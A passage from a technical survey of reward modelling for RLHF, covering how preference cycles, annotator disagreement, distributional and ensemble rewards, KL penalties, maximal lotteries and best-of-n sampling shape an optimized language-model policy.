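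The setup also used frozen sentence encoders, whereas developers of working reward models usually fine-tune the whole network, which can learn to separate responses when the labels require it. In a large network, two different texts will rarely have identical hidden states. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) finds that meaning-preserving edits to a response can reverse a reward model's preference, so the model must be distinguishing between paraphrases.

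If every response has its own hidden state, the embedding loss is zero and all the excess loss counts as agreement cost. That includes errors unrelated to cycles, such as those that arise because a linear score head cannot favor medium-length answers. To be useful for a large reward model, the split would need a rule for when two hidden states are close enough to count as the same.

A lower loss also does not guarantee a better policy. Sun and colleagues point out that picking the best of several sampled responses requires only the correct order, not accurate probabilities. Doubling every margin can greatly increase the loss without changing which response is picked. A model can also reduce its average loss on many mediocre responses while ordering the best few incorrectly.

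### The same split in direct preference optimization

Dong and colleagues show that the excess loss splits the same way under direct preference optimization (DPO), where the rewards come from the policy's own probabilities. Here the representation is the sequence of the network's features at each token. A DPO reward must be a sum of one term per token, but they prove that this constraint adds no further excess loss if the features identify which opening tokens two responses share.

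The lower bound for DPO needs two corrections. It multiplies the average squared difference between p and q by 8, but the inequality used in the proof supports only a factor of 2. With the coarse representation in the binary example, p and q differ by 1/6 on every pair, so a factor of 8 would require an embedding loss of at least 0.22. The actual loss is 0.057, and a factor of 2 gives a valid bound of 0.056. The theorem also omits the limit on margins, which the proof needs here as well.

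Under DPO, labels that agree in meaning can work against each other if their wording differs, because DPO's rewards depend more on exact wording than those of a model with a score head. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward on statements with which a model could agree or disagree, using four handwritten responses that expressed agreement (chosen) and four that expressed disagreement (rejected). Both kinds ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the models with a score head were still 100% accurate, but the DPO-style rewards were only about 2% accurate. DPO training had raised the reward for the original wordings of agreement while lowering it, relative to disagreement, for paraphrases of them.

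In their DPO experiments, Dong and colleagues kept the policy fixed and averaged its rewards within each group. The total loss was again often lowest at an intermediate dimension. They did not refit the rewards at each dimension, so finer representations were not guaranteed to fit at least as well. Averaging can reduce the loss by shrinking overconfident margins.

### Repeated rounds of reward fitting and policy updates

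Dong and colleagues also ask whether training could find a good representation by itself if the developer keeps refitting the reward model as the policy changes. In their model, each round fits a reward r to comparisons of the current policy's responses. An update then multiplies the probability of each response by exp(b·r), with b > 0, and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Responses with higher rewards become more common, and the next round draws its comparisons from the new mix.

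This procedure does not guarantee that either source of error shrinks. The embedding error grows if the reward favors responses whose preferences the representation captures poorly, and cycles become more common if it favors responses in cycles. In a ten-round simulation that started from a representation unable to distinguish any responses, the embedding error and the total excess loss grew, while the agreement cost rose or fell depending on the dimension.

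Provably, the process can settle only where the reward is constant on the data, because multiplying by exp(b·r) leaves the probabilities unchanged only if every response the policy still produces has the same score.

Otherwise, the top score can keep rotating among responses even though nobody's preferences change, as the Condorcet trio shows. Suppose A makes up half of the responses, and B and C a quarter each. As with the near-copies in the previous section, this favors the response that usually beats the overrepresented one, so C scores highest and becomes more common. Once C is common enough, B scores highest, and later A does.

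A constant reward, which Dong and colleagues treat as a degenerate outcome, isn't always a failure. The reward is also constant on the data if the policy has learned to produce only the single best response. The result also depends on each update starting from the previous policy. A penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model would let the process settle with unequal scores. The paper calls the process joint training of the embedding and the reward, but the result does not cover the usual practice of training both together on a fixed set of labels.

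## What a single score cannot say about disagreement

Even when a model can distinguish every response, turning preferences into scores loses information in two steps. First, pooling the votes on a pair into one probability discards who cast them, so very different groups of annotators can produce the same probability. Second, fitting scores discards part of the probabilities. Sixteen responses have 120 pairwise probabilities but only 15 independent score differences, so many sets of preferences lead to the same score differences.

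### Four ways to reach a margin of zero

Suppose 12 annotators compare three responses and must pick a winner every time, so anyone who is indifferent tosses a coin. In each row of this table, A and B can get equal or nearly equal scores. The counts for coin tosses are averages.

| Situation | A over B | B over C | C over A | Votes for best of three (A, B, C) | Annotators who switch on A and B when asked again |
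|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is indifferent | 6:6 | 6:6 | 6:6 | 4, 4, 4 | 6 |
| Two opposed camps | 6:6 | 6:6 | 6:6 | 6, 6, 0 | 0 |
| Preference cycle | 8:4 | 8:4 | 8:4 | 4, 4, 4 | 0 |
| No relevant data | none | none | none | unknown | unknown |

One camp ranks the options A, C, B, and the other ranks them B, C, A. The cycle comes from the three Condorcet rankings, with four annotators holding each. If no labels compare A and B, the margin between them depends on what the network learned from other pairs. It can stay near zero if A and B differ only in ways that no label taught the network to score higher or lower.

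A developer would want to treat these cases differently. If everyone is indifferent, the tie is correct and the developer can choose the response that costs less to generate. If there are two camps, either choice disappoints half the users. The assistant could ask what the user wants, adapt to each user, or give response C, which is everyone's second choice. In the cycle, two thirds of people prefer A to B, so the developer should consult the pairwise votes instead of the scores and check whether annotators changed criteria between pairs. If there are no data, the developer needs to collect some.

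### Questions that separate the cases

The indifferent annotators and the two camps produce identical pairwise votes, so no method that uses only those votes can tell the two groups apart. Asking annotators to pick the best of the three options separates them, because C gets a third of the votes from the indifferent annotators and none from the two camps.

Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, for a model in which people's values for the responses follow a joint normal distribution. Its correlations describe, for example, whether people who like A tend to dislike B. If all the average values are equal, every pairwise probability is one half whatever the correlations are. Even when the averages differ, infinitely many distributions fit the same pairwise data. Best-of-three choices determine the distribution,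 apart from shifts and changes of scale that never affect a choice.

Asking the same people again also helps. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, describe the annotators of a pair by three quantities. An annotator's lean runs from −1 (always picks B) to +1 (always picks A), and the first quantity is the average lean. The second, persistent disagreement, is the variance of the lean across annotators. The third is the share of answers that would be "no preference" if the form allowed it. Anonymous forced choices reveal only the average lean. The other two can take any values that satisfy

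persistent disagreement ≤ 1 − no-preference share − (average lean)²,

as long as the no-preference share is at most 1 minus the size of the average lean.

A 75% preference for A, for example, means an average lean of 0.5. Three quite different populations could produce it:

| Population | Persistent disagreement | No-preference share | Chance that one annotator gives two different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
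| Everyone picks A 75% of the time | 0 | 0 | 37.5% |
| 75% always pick A, 25% always pick B | 0.75 | 0 | 0% |
| Half always pick A, half have no preference | 0.25 | 0.5 | 25% |

Two different annotators disagree 37.5% of the time in all three cases. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the rate of disagreement between two annotators, minus the chance that one annotator contradicts themselves, always equals half the persistent disagreement. Offering a "no preference" option directly measures how many people have no preference. The researchers suggest collecting more information where many people have no preference, personalizing where persistent disagreement is high, and averaging the votes otherwise.

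The data requirements are harder to meet. In simulations with 512 ordinary labels per pair and up to 64 labels of each additional kind, only the combination of repeats and a "no preference" option reliably identified all three cases. The theoretical guarantee requires about 36,000 ordinary labels and 9,000 repeats on a single pair for 95% confidence at the thresholds used in the simulation, so a developer would have to pool similar pairs. The method also assumes that an annotator's second answer is independent of the first, but real annotators may remember what they chose, which would make their disagreement look more persistent than it is.

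### How often annotators disagree, and why

*Diverging Preferences* by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) is the most detailed study of disagreement in real preference data. This team, which is not the one that trained models on cycles, obtained the individual votes behind two datasets previously released with only aggregated labels. The figures below come from the paper's November 2024 preprint.

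MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each judged by four people who could choose a tie or mark a preference as slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs. Three to five people rated each response from 1 to 5, and Zhang and colleagues treated the difference between an annotator's two ratings as a preference. They called a pair diverging if annotators preferred different responses, leaving out pairs where everyone's preference was slight or a tie. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge.

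These rates depend heavily on the number of votes. If every annotator independently picked the better response 90% of the time, four annotators would split on 34% of pairs and three on 27%. The rates alone therefore can't show whether people want different things.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) reports another measure, the average share of votes that went to the majority's choice. The last column below gives the share expected if every vote were a coin toss.

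| Dataset | Source of votes | Votes per pair | Average majority share | Coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | people | 4.0 | 63% | 69% |
| HelpSteer2 | people | 3.5 | 74% | about 72% |
| PersonalLLM | model-based scores | 10 | 76% | 62% |
| Reddit TL;DR | people | 7.6 | 84% | about 65% |

The MultiPref share is lower than coin tosses would produce, which is hard to explain unless ties count as partial votes. People clearly disagreed less about the Reddit TL;DR summaries than about the open-ended requests in the other human datasets.

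Groups of annotators also disagree with each other. *Whose Gold?* (2026) found that expert and crowd majorities chose opposite winners on 9.2% of a subset of MultiPref. These reversals were no more common when the two language models being compared were closely matched. Both groups ranked six models in the same order because the reversals cancelled out. A reward model learns from individual pairs, so it doesn't fully benefit from this cancellation. But MultiPref has only four votes per pair, so two panels drawn from the same crowd would also disagree on some pairs.

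To find the causes, Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and developed ten categories. Three of them then labelled 50 new pairs per dataset to check that they applied the categories consistently, and their agreement was moderate (Cohen's kappa of 0.59 and 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). A pair can have several causes:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
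| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusing or complying | 5% | 4% |
| Claims about the model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Errors in the responses | 14% | 24% |

In one typical pair, the two answers to a question about whether gold or silver makes the better gift were 356 and 53 words long. Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual preferences influence more than 75% of disagreements. Their samples are small, and they inferred the causes from the text without asking the annotators. Even if there is a plausible reason to prefer the short answer, an annotator who chose it might not choose it again.

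### Confident scores on divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct as a Bradley–Terry reward model, once on majority labels and once on every annotator's label as a separate example. On held-out pairs they measured the probability that the model gave to whichever response it scored higher:

| Held-out pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
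|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on a winner | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Most annotators chose a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Diverging | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Diverging, with significant preferences on both sides | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |

Training on all the labels made the model less confident everywhere. But on MultiPref it was nearly as confident about divided pairs (0.663) as about agreed ones (0.669), and with 178 and 127 test pairs in these groups, the difference is too small to mean much. On HelpSteer2 the model was modestly less confident about divided pairs than about agreed ones. Both models were less confident about ties, so a small margin is a better sign of indifference than of disagreement, and most divided pairs are among the confident predictions.

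The split-vote formula gives a 2:2 pair a margin of zero, but it applies only when the pair has its own votes and its own margin. A held-out pair has no votes in the training data, so the network must predict its margin from features it shares with other pairs. Suppose half the pairs are unanimous, half are evenly split, and the features don't distinguish the two kinds. The best prediction is then 75% for every pair. Training on all labels lowers the average confidence to the right level, but the model can still be underconfident on agreed pairs and overconfident on divided ones. The information about which pairs divide people is part of what the previous section called the embedding loss.

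Better features would not remove the problem entirely. Suppose 70% of people prefer the longer of any two answers and 30% prefer the shorter. With three answers of different lengths, all three pairs are split 70:30. No set of scores can reproduce this, because a 70:30 split requires a margin of 0.85, and two such margins put the longest answer 1.69 above the shortest, which corresponds to 84%. If annotators compare the pairs equally often, the fitted model predicts 64% for neighbouring lengths and 76% for the longest against the shortest. It is most confident about that last pair, although people are equally divided on all three. This may be why, in both datasets, the models were more confident about diverging pairs with significant preferences on both sides than about diverging pairs in general, since large differences can provoke strong views in both directions.

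Using small margins to find divided pairs therefore fails. Zhang and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random divided pair as more likely to be divided than a random other pair. Guessing gives 0.5. On MultiPref, the Bradley–Terry models scored 0.458 with majority labels and 0.438 with all labels, and on HelpSteer2 they scored 0.482 and 0.489.

A language model judge that compared the responses directly had a similar problem, so switching from scores to direct comparison does not by itself make a model recognize disagreement. On MultiPref, the judge named a winner for 74% of diverging pairs, about the same as for pairs with an agreed winner (73%), and for 43% of ties.

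### Rewards with a spread

A reward model can keep more information by predicting a distribution of rewards for each response. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this distributional preference learning and designed it to detect hidden context, which is anything that affects the labels but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity. Unlike ordinary uncertainty about a reward, the spread caused by hidden context should remain even with unlimited data.

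The simplest version gives each response a mean μ and a standard deviation s. The predicted preference is

P(A beats B) = Φ( (μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If A has mean 2, B has mean 0 and both have a standard deviation of 1, the model predicts 92%.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) states as a proposition that multiplying every mean and every standard deviation in this formula by the same positive number leaves every prediction unchanged. For example, means of 4 and 0 with standard deviations of 2 also give 92%. The labels therefore cannot determine how large the spread is.

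Annotators compare responses to the same prompt, so the overall factor could differ from prompt to prompt without changing any prediction. Pairwise labels alone therefore cannot show whether one prompt is more divisive than another. Any such comparison depends on how the network generalizes across prompts. A single factor shared by all prompts would be harmless if the developer only wanted to know which responses divide people most.

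For a single prompt, comparing two responses gives one probability, which isn't enough to determine both the difference in means and the ratio of the spreads, the two unknowns left after fixing the scale and the zero point. Three responses give three probabilities for four unknowns. Four responses give six probabilities for six unknowns, so a solution may be possible. However, if two responses have equal means, the predicted preference between them is 50% whatever their spreads are. The votes on an evenly split pair therefore provide no information about the spreads, even though this is where a developer most wants to know them.

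This explains much of the difference between two methods that Zhang and colleagues tested. They trained one mean-and-variance model on wins and losses alone, as Siththaranjan and colleagues had done, and another that also used the strength of each preference. In the second model, a reward difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. These cut-offs fix the scale, because doubling the means and spreads would now make the model predict fewer ties.

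| Model | AUROC, MultiPref | AUROC, HelpSteer2 | Preference accuracy, MultiPref |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 | 66.3% |
| Mean and variance, wins and losses only | 0.549 | 0.573 | 53.3% |
| Mean and variance, with preference strength | 0.615 | 0.582 | 66.4% |
| Distribution over 1–5 ratings | not tested | 0.648 | not tested |

The best distributional models improved AUROC by about 0.16 on each dataset without a large loss of accuracy. An AUROC of 0.615 is still weak, since the model ranks a divided pair below one that is not divided 38% of the time. The model may be more useful for finding extreme cases. Zhang and colleagues used the ratings model to rank the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, by how divisive their responses were. Among the top 50, they found 21 that involved a conflict over whether to comply or refuse and 8 that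 were ambiguous.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested whether hidden context can be detected across a whole dataset. They calculated r², the share of the variation in rewards that comes from differences between the means rather than from the spread around them. A low r² suggests that hidden context matters. For HH-RLHF, the mean-and-variance model gave 0.89 on the helpful subset, 0.77 on the harmless subset and 0.53 on the two combined. A second model, which predicted probabilities for a fixed set of reward levels, gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both models detected the mixture of criteria, with the lowest r² on the combined data. But the first model's score for the combined data, 0.53, is the same as the second model's score for the harmless subset alone, so r² is useful only for comparing datasets with the same model. Multiplying all the means and spreads by a single factor doesn't change r²,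 but using different factors for different prompts would.

Fang and colleagues set the scale with anchor labels, which record whether a response is better than a low threshold and whether it is better than a high one. Two thresholds are enough to determine a mean and a standard deviation for every response. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If 84% of judgements place a response above the low threshold and 16% place it above the high one, its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. If the shares are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2.

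In the experiments, however, the anchor labels came from another reward model or a language model judge, which gave each response one score. The anchors therefore show how hard that score is to predict from the response, which may have little to do with disagreement among people. The anchors may also have raised accuracy simply by passing on a stronger model's judgement. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on MultiPref, accuracy on RewardBench was 71.7% for Bradley–Terry with soft labels, 73.2% for the mean-and-variance model without anchors and 80.4% with anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, the anchored model scored 58.2% and Bradley–Terry 59.3%. A fairer test would give the Bradley–Terry model the same anchor labels.

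Two opposing camps can also have the same mean and spread as a broad range of mild opinions. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) allows distributions with several peaks, and these appeared more often on HelpSteer2 examples where annotators disagreed more strongly. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) predicts probabilities for grades of quality but defines disagreement more narrowly, as cases where annotators agree on which response is better but grade the pair differently. For example, one annotator might grade the two responses good and normal, while another grades them good and bad. This definition excludes camps with opposite rankings.

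### Several reward functions instead of one

Halpern and colleagues replace the single reward with an ensemble of reward functions, each with a weight. The ensemble is calibrated if the total weight of the functions that score A above B equals the share of annotators who prefer A. If annotators favor A three to one, functions with three quarters of the weight should score A higher.

An ensemble can represent some preferences that a single set of scores cannot. Three equally weighted functions with the Condorcet trio's rankings reproduce its two-thirds majorities exactly. But any strict ranking agrees with at most two links of a three-response cycle, so an ensemble's three probabilities around the loop cannot add up to more than 2. The earlier 90/60/60 cycle adds up to 2.1, so no ensemble can match it, and no population of annotators with consistent rankings could have produced it.

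Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard even for one prompt with known preference probabilities, but approximate calibration needs few functions. If we drew k annotators at random and used their rankings, the share preferring A would have a variance of p(1 − p)/k, where p is the probability that a random annotator prefers A. This variance is at most 1/(4k), so some ensemble of 25 functions has a typical error of at most 10 percentage points, and some ensemble of eight has a typical error of at most 18.

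In practice, Halpern and colleagues don't know any annotator's full ranking. They fit one reward model to the vote shares, fit the next to the remaining error, and adjust the weights after each step. They trained eight models this way on each of the four datasets in the earlier table. Two to four were enough to get a lower squared error on held-out prompts than any single reward function that always picks one winner.

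A function that always picks the majority's choice is a low bar. If the majority share is p, its squared error is (1 − p)², while a constant prediction of 50% has an error of (p − ½)². The first error exceeds the second by ¾ − p, so the constant prediction does better whenever the average majority share is below 75%. The reported averages are 63% for MultiPref and 74% for HelpSteer2. Two reward functions with opposite rankings and equal weights would therefore beat the bar on both datasets, because together they always predict 50%, even though they contain no information about the responses. A Bradley–Terry model trained on soft labels is the more relevant comparison because it can predict 63% directly.

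The functions in a calibrated ensemble also may not correspond to real groups of people. The two camps in the opening table could be represented by the rankings A, C, B and B, C, A, but the rankings A, B, C and C, B, A fit the same 50% votes. An ensemble with the second pair would include a function that ranks C first, although neither camp does. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise votes are not enough to recover the true mixture, and aim only for an ensemble that matches the votes. They found that the functions in each ensemble ranked new responses quite differently, but different training seeds can also make reward models differ.

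### Disagreement that is worth averaging out

Some disagreement is error, and preserving it would add noise. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) argues that the more strongly a minority label conflicts with a general reward model, the less likely it is to express a real preference. Its training loss gives less weight to labels that conflict more.

The argument is sound for lopsided pairs. If 5% of labels are mistakes and 2% of people really prefer B, only 28% of the votes for B come from people who prefer it, and the rest are mistakes. If 30% really prefer B, that share rises to 89%. Reducing the weight of minority votes makes sense in the first case but removes real information in the second.

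To apply this, a developer has to know which pairs are lopsided, and a reward model's confidence is a poor guide. Zhang and colleagues' majority-label model was about equally confident on MultiPref pairs that divided annotators and pairs they agreed on, so weights based on its margins would suppress real minority preferences along with labeling mistakes. Weights from a model that could distinguish divided pairs would work better.

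Overruling some annotators is easier to justify when a response contains an error. Such errors contributed to 14% of the disagreements examined in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. If one annotator notices a false claim and another misses it, their disagreement doesn't reflect different values, and the developer should want the model to learn the judgement of the annotator who noticed it. A majority vote helps only if most annotators notice the error. If most miss it, the developer needs a fact-check or an expert to find out that the minority label is correct.

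Repeat judgements by the same person would help to identify slips and passing moods. Neither dataset is designed to collect repeat judgements, since the votes on each pair come from different people. A developer could ask a sample of annotators to repeat some comparisons after a delay, and use the results to estimate how much of the disagreement to average out.

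## How the distortions reach the optimized policy

A reward model's scores affect users through the responses of a policy that a developer has trained or filtered with those scores. Depending on the optimization method and its settings, this step can cancel one distortion while enlarging another. For example, halving every margin may not change the policy's output, while a score gap of 0.13 that arose from uneven sampling may determine nearly all of it.

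### The optimum under a KL penalty

In standard RLHF, the developer looks for a policy π that earns high rewards without moving far from a reference model π_ref, usually the policy as it stood before this stage of training. For one prompt, the objective is:

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / π_ref(y)],

where the sums run over all responses y. The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence from the reference model, and the coefficient β sets its cost.

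To find the best policy, multiply each response's reference probability by exp(r(y)/β) and rescale so that the results sum to one:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β ln[π*(y) / π_ref(y)] + β ln Z. Putting this back into the objective leaves

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same formula using calculus. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) treat the reference model as a prior that the reward updates. They note that without the penalty, maximizing reward turns the language model into a degenerate distribution.

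The formula is easier to use as a ratio of two responses:

π*(A) / π*(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] × exp([r(A) − r(B)] / β).

Only the margin matters, so a constant added to every score for a prompt cancels, as it did in the Bradley–Terry loss. If the margin equals the log-odds, the last factor is the odds of the preference raised to the power 1/β. Suppose 75% of people prefer A to B and the reference model produces both equally often. With β = 1, the policy gives A three times as often as B, which matches the 3-to-1 split in preferences. With β = 0.1, the ratio is 3^10, or 59,049 to 1. Even a perfectly calibrated reward model therefore produces a policy that almost always gives the majority's choice, unless β is large.

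The formula also shows that uniform shrinkage is harmless if the developer tunes β by checking the policy's outputs. Halving every reward has the same effect on the optimum as doubling β, because ½r − β KL is half of r − 2β KL, so the developer will correct for the shrinkage without noticing it. No single β can correct uneven shrinkage. If careless annotators labeled the medical prompts and careful ones labeled the coding prompts, any β that suits one set of prompts will move the policy too far or too little on the other.

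### Ties and near-ties

When two responses have equal scores, their exponential factors cancel and the optimized policy produces them in the same proportions as the reference model. If annotators split evenly between A and B, and the reference model produces A nine times as often as B, the optimized policy will too, although half the annotators prefer B. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, list equal rewards and weak penalties among the common settings in which the optimum itself is concentrated on few outputs.

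Trained policies may not preserve even these proportions. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the loss of variety to the goal of maximizing average reward, which the KL penalty only counteracts. Suppose a policy has one adjustable logit per response and produces A 50% of the time and B and C 25% each. A and B earn a reward of 1 and C earns 0, so the average is 0.75. The gradient of the average reward for each logit is the response's probability times its reward minus the average, which is 0.125 for A and 0.0625 for B. A therefore becomes more likely relative to B, even though their rewards are equal. The penalty would eventually restore the balance, but training may stop first. If all three rewards were equal, the gradient would be zero and this drift would not start.

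Exact ties are rare in a trained reward model, and a small β magnifies whatever gap replaces them. In the Condorcet trio, comparing A with B twice as often as the other pairs gave A a score of about 0.13, C a score of 0 and B a score of −0.13. The 90/60/60 cycle gave scores of about 0.42, 0 and −0.42. With a reference model that produces A, B and C equally often, A's share of the optimal policy's output is:

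| β | Condorcet trio, A–B compared twice as often | 90/60/60 cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 62% |
| 0.1 | 75% | 98.5% |
| 0.02 | 99.9% | over 99.99% |

In the middle column, people's preferences give A no advantage. The sampling schedule alone raises A's share of the output from a third to three quarters at β = 0.1, and to nearly all of it at β = 0.02.

A real network cannot represent every possible distribution, which may make matters worse. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, of two policies a network can reach, the one with the higher average reward eventually scores better as β falls, even if it is further from the reference model. The policies with the highest rewards tend to be concentrated on a few outputs. The paper's prediction of collapse onto such a policy is qualitative and does not include the β at which to expect it.

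### The policy trained on the 90/60/60 cycle

At β = 0.1, the optimal policy for the 90/60/60 cycle produces A about 98% of the time, C about 1.5% and B about 0.02%. But 60% of people prefer C to A, so annotators comparing this policy with one that always produces C would prefer the second policy's response about 60% of the time.

An ordinary evaluation would not reveal the problem. Developers often measure a policy's win rate against the model they started from. In this example, that model produces the three responses equally often. A wins 90% of comparisons with B, 40% with C and 50% with itself, so the optimized policy beats its starting point about 60% of the time. This is a real improvement, but most people would still prefer a simpler policy that the reward model ranked lower.

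The reference model can change the result. If it produced A 1% of the time, B 49% and C 50%, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 would give A 56% of the time and C 43%. The balance between A and C then depends on both the fitted scores and the text that the reference model learned from, neither of which contains the 60% preference for C over A.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* proves that the penalty prevents collapse, meaning that every response the reference model can produce keeps a nonzero probability. This guarantee is weak in practice, since with β = 0.02 and equal reference probabilities, C keeps only about one billionth of the probability.

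This kind of failure can occur without a cycle. In the earlier 60/60/90 example, a majority prefers A to each rival, but the fitted reward is about 0.15 higher for B than for A. At β = 0.1, that small margin makes the policy choose B 81% of the time and A 19%. A developer might lower β to follow the reward model more faithfully, but this would move the policy further from the majority's choice.

### The maximal lottery

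Voting theory offers a rule that works directly with the pairwise preferences. A maximal lottery is a mixture of responses that no alternative beats on average. If q(i) is the share of response i and p(i, j) is the probability that people prefer i to j, the shares must satisfy

Σᵢ q(i) [p(i, j) − p(j, i)] ≥ 0 for every response j.

In the 90/60/60 cycle, A leads B by 80 percentage points, B leads C by 20, and C leads A by 20. Since all three responses appear in the mixture, each must tie with the mixture. For A to tie, its gains against B must cancel its losses to C, so 0.8q(B) = 0.2q(C). For B to tie, 0.8q(A) must equal 0.2q(C). A and B therefore each get a quarter of C's share, and the lottery is 1/6 for A, 1/6 for B and 2/3 for C.

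In a cycle of three, each response's share is proportional to the lead between the other two. C gets the largest share because A's lead over B is the largest, which makes A the most important response to beat, and C beats it. In the fitted scores, the large win over B benefits A instead.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose training policies towards this lottery. If one response beats every rival by a majority, the lottery always picks it. Adding near-copies of a response does not change the total probability of the others, and in the symmetric Condorcet trio each response has a probability of one third. Nash learning from human feedback replaces the reward model with a model of pairwise preferences and looks for a policy that no opposing policy beats. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that its solution is the same lottery, provided that indifferent annotators choose at random.

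The lottery also has drawbacks. It produces B a sixth of the time, although 90% of people prefer A to B. It wins only half the time against the starting policy that produces each response equally often, while the reward-trained policy wins 60% of the time. The lottery protects against the worst opponent, but a developer who cares about average performance against a fixed set of rivals may reasonably prefer A.

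Estimates of the lottery can also be unstable when preferences are close to evenly split. If 60% of the population prefers C to A but only ten people compare them, there is about a 17% chance that fewer than half will choose C. A would then appear to beat both rivals, and its share of the lottery would jump from one sixth to 100%.

Liu and colleagues, who proved the earlier theorem on Condorcet cycles, show that Nash learning without a KL penalty produces a mixture of responses exactly when no response beats all the others by a majority. They present this as a way to preserve minority preferences, because a policy fully optimized against a reward model tends to collapse to one response. Under their Luce model with three annotators, the chance that one response beats all the others by a majority falls roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of responses.

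The claim about minorities holds only when no response is preferred by a majority to every other. If there are only two responses, A and B, and 51% of people prefer A, the lottery always gives A. Cycles under the Luce model with unequal weights disappear as the panel grows, so Nash learning with a large enough panel will also collapse to a single response.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the contrast on a prompt that asked for a favorite color. They generated 2,048 labels from simulated voters and trained three copies of Gemma 2 2B, using the version without instruction tuning. The first copy became the reward model. They trained the second as a policy against that reward model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They trained the third with Self-Play Preference Optimization, a Nash learning method.

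With cyclic voters, the PPO policy chose a single color, green in the reported run, with a probability of about one. The self-play policy chose each color about a third of the time. Of the five voters in the earlier example, three rank blue first, but the Borda counts favor red. With these voters, PPO almost always chose red and self-play chose blue. Removing green from the options made PPO switch to blue.

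These results agree with the calculations, but the collapse in the cyclic case needs further explanation. Random variation in 2,048 labels would typically create gaps of only about 0.06 between the fitted scores. At β = 0.1, a gap of that size would less than double the odds of the leading color. A probability near one therefore implies a very weak penalty, or a reward model whose scores were further apart than the labels justified. Maura-Rivero and colleagues acknowledge that their predictions assume a negligible penalty. The experiment used one prompt and three one-word answers, so it does not show how often cycles determine a policy's behavior on ordinary requests.

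### Best-of-n uses only the order

In best-of-n sampling, the developer leaves the language model unchanged and keeps the highest-scoring of n responses. Only the order of the scores matters, so shrinkage that preserves the ranking does not change which response is kept.

Best-of-n sampling handles arbitrary rankings worse because it ignores the size of a lead, so a lead of 0.001 counts as much as a lead of 5. If a model produces A, B and C equally often and A has the highest score, best-of-n returns A whenever at least one of the n samples is A. This happens with probability 1 − (2/3)ⁿ, which is 80% for n = 4 and 99.8% for n = 16. The result is the same for the 90/60/60 cycle and for the Condorcet trio with extra A–B labels, although A's score is three times as high in the first. By contrast, under a KL penalty with β = 0.1, the smaller margin in the Condorcet trio left B and C together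 with a quarter of the output.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a perfectly accurate reward model, one that orders every pair correctly, is always optimal for best-of-n. No scalar reward model can order every pair in a preference cycle correctly.

### Small reward variance slows learning

Reinforcement learning also depends on the distances between scores. Razin and colleagues measure these distances with the reward variance, the variance of the scores across responses that the current policy would produce to a prompt. It equals half the average squared margin between two such responses. When the variance is small, the policy gradient is small, so the policy barely changes.

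The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is provably at least proportional to the reward variance to the power −1/3. Halving all the margins cuts the variance to a quarter, which raises this lower bound by a factor of 1.6. The actual delay can be longer. With very small training steps and no KL penalty, halving the rewards halves every gradient and exactly doubles the training time. Developers can offset a uniform change like this with a higher learning rate, and Adam, the most common training algorithm for neural networks, largely adjusts for gradient size automatically.

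Razin and colleagues therefore put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing them, so that the remaining differences reflected how well each one separated the policy's own responses. They used the reward model ArmoRM as the true reward and a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model as the policy. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback. They made a sixth by flattening ArmoRM's rewards while preserving their order, so it ranked every pair correctly but had compressed scores.

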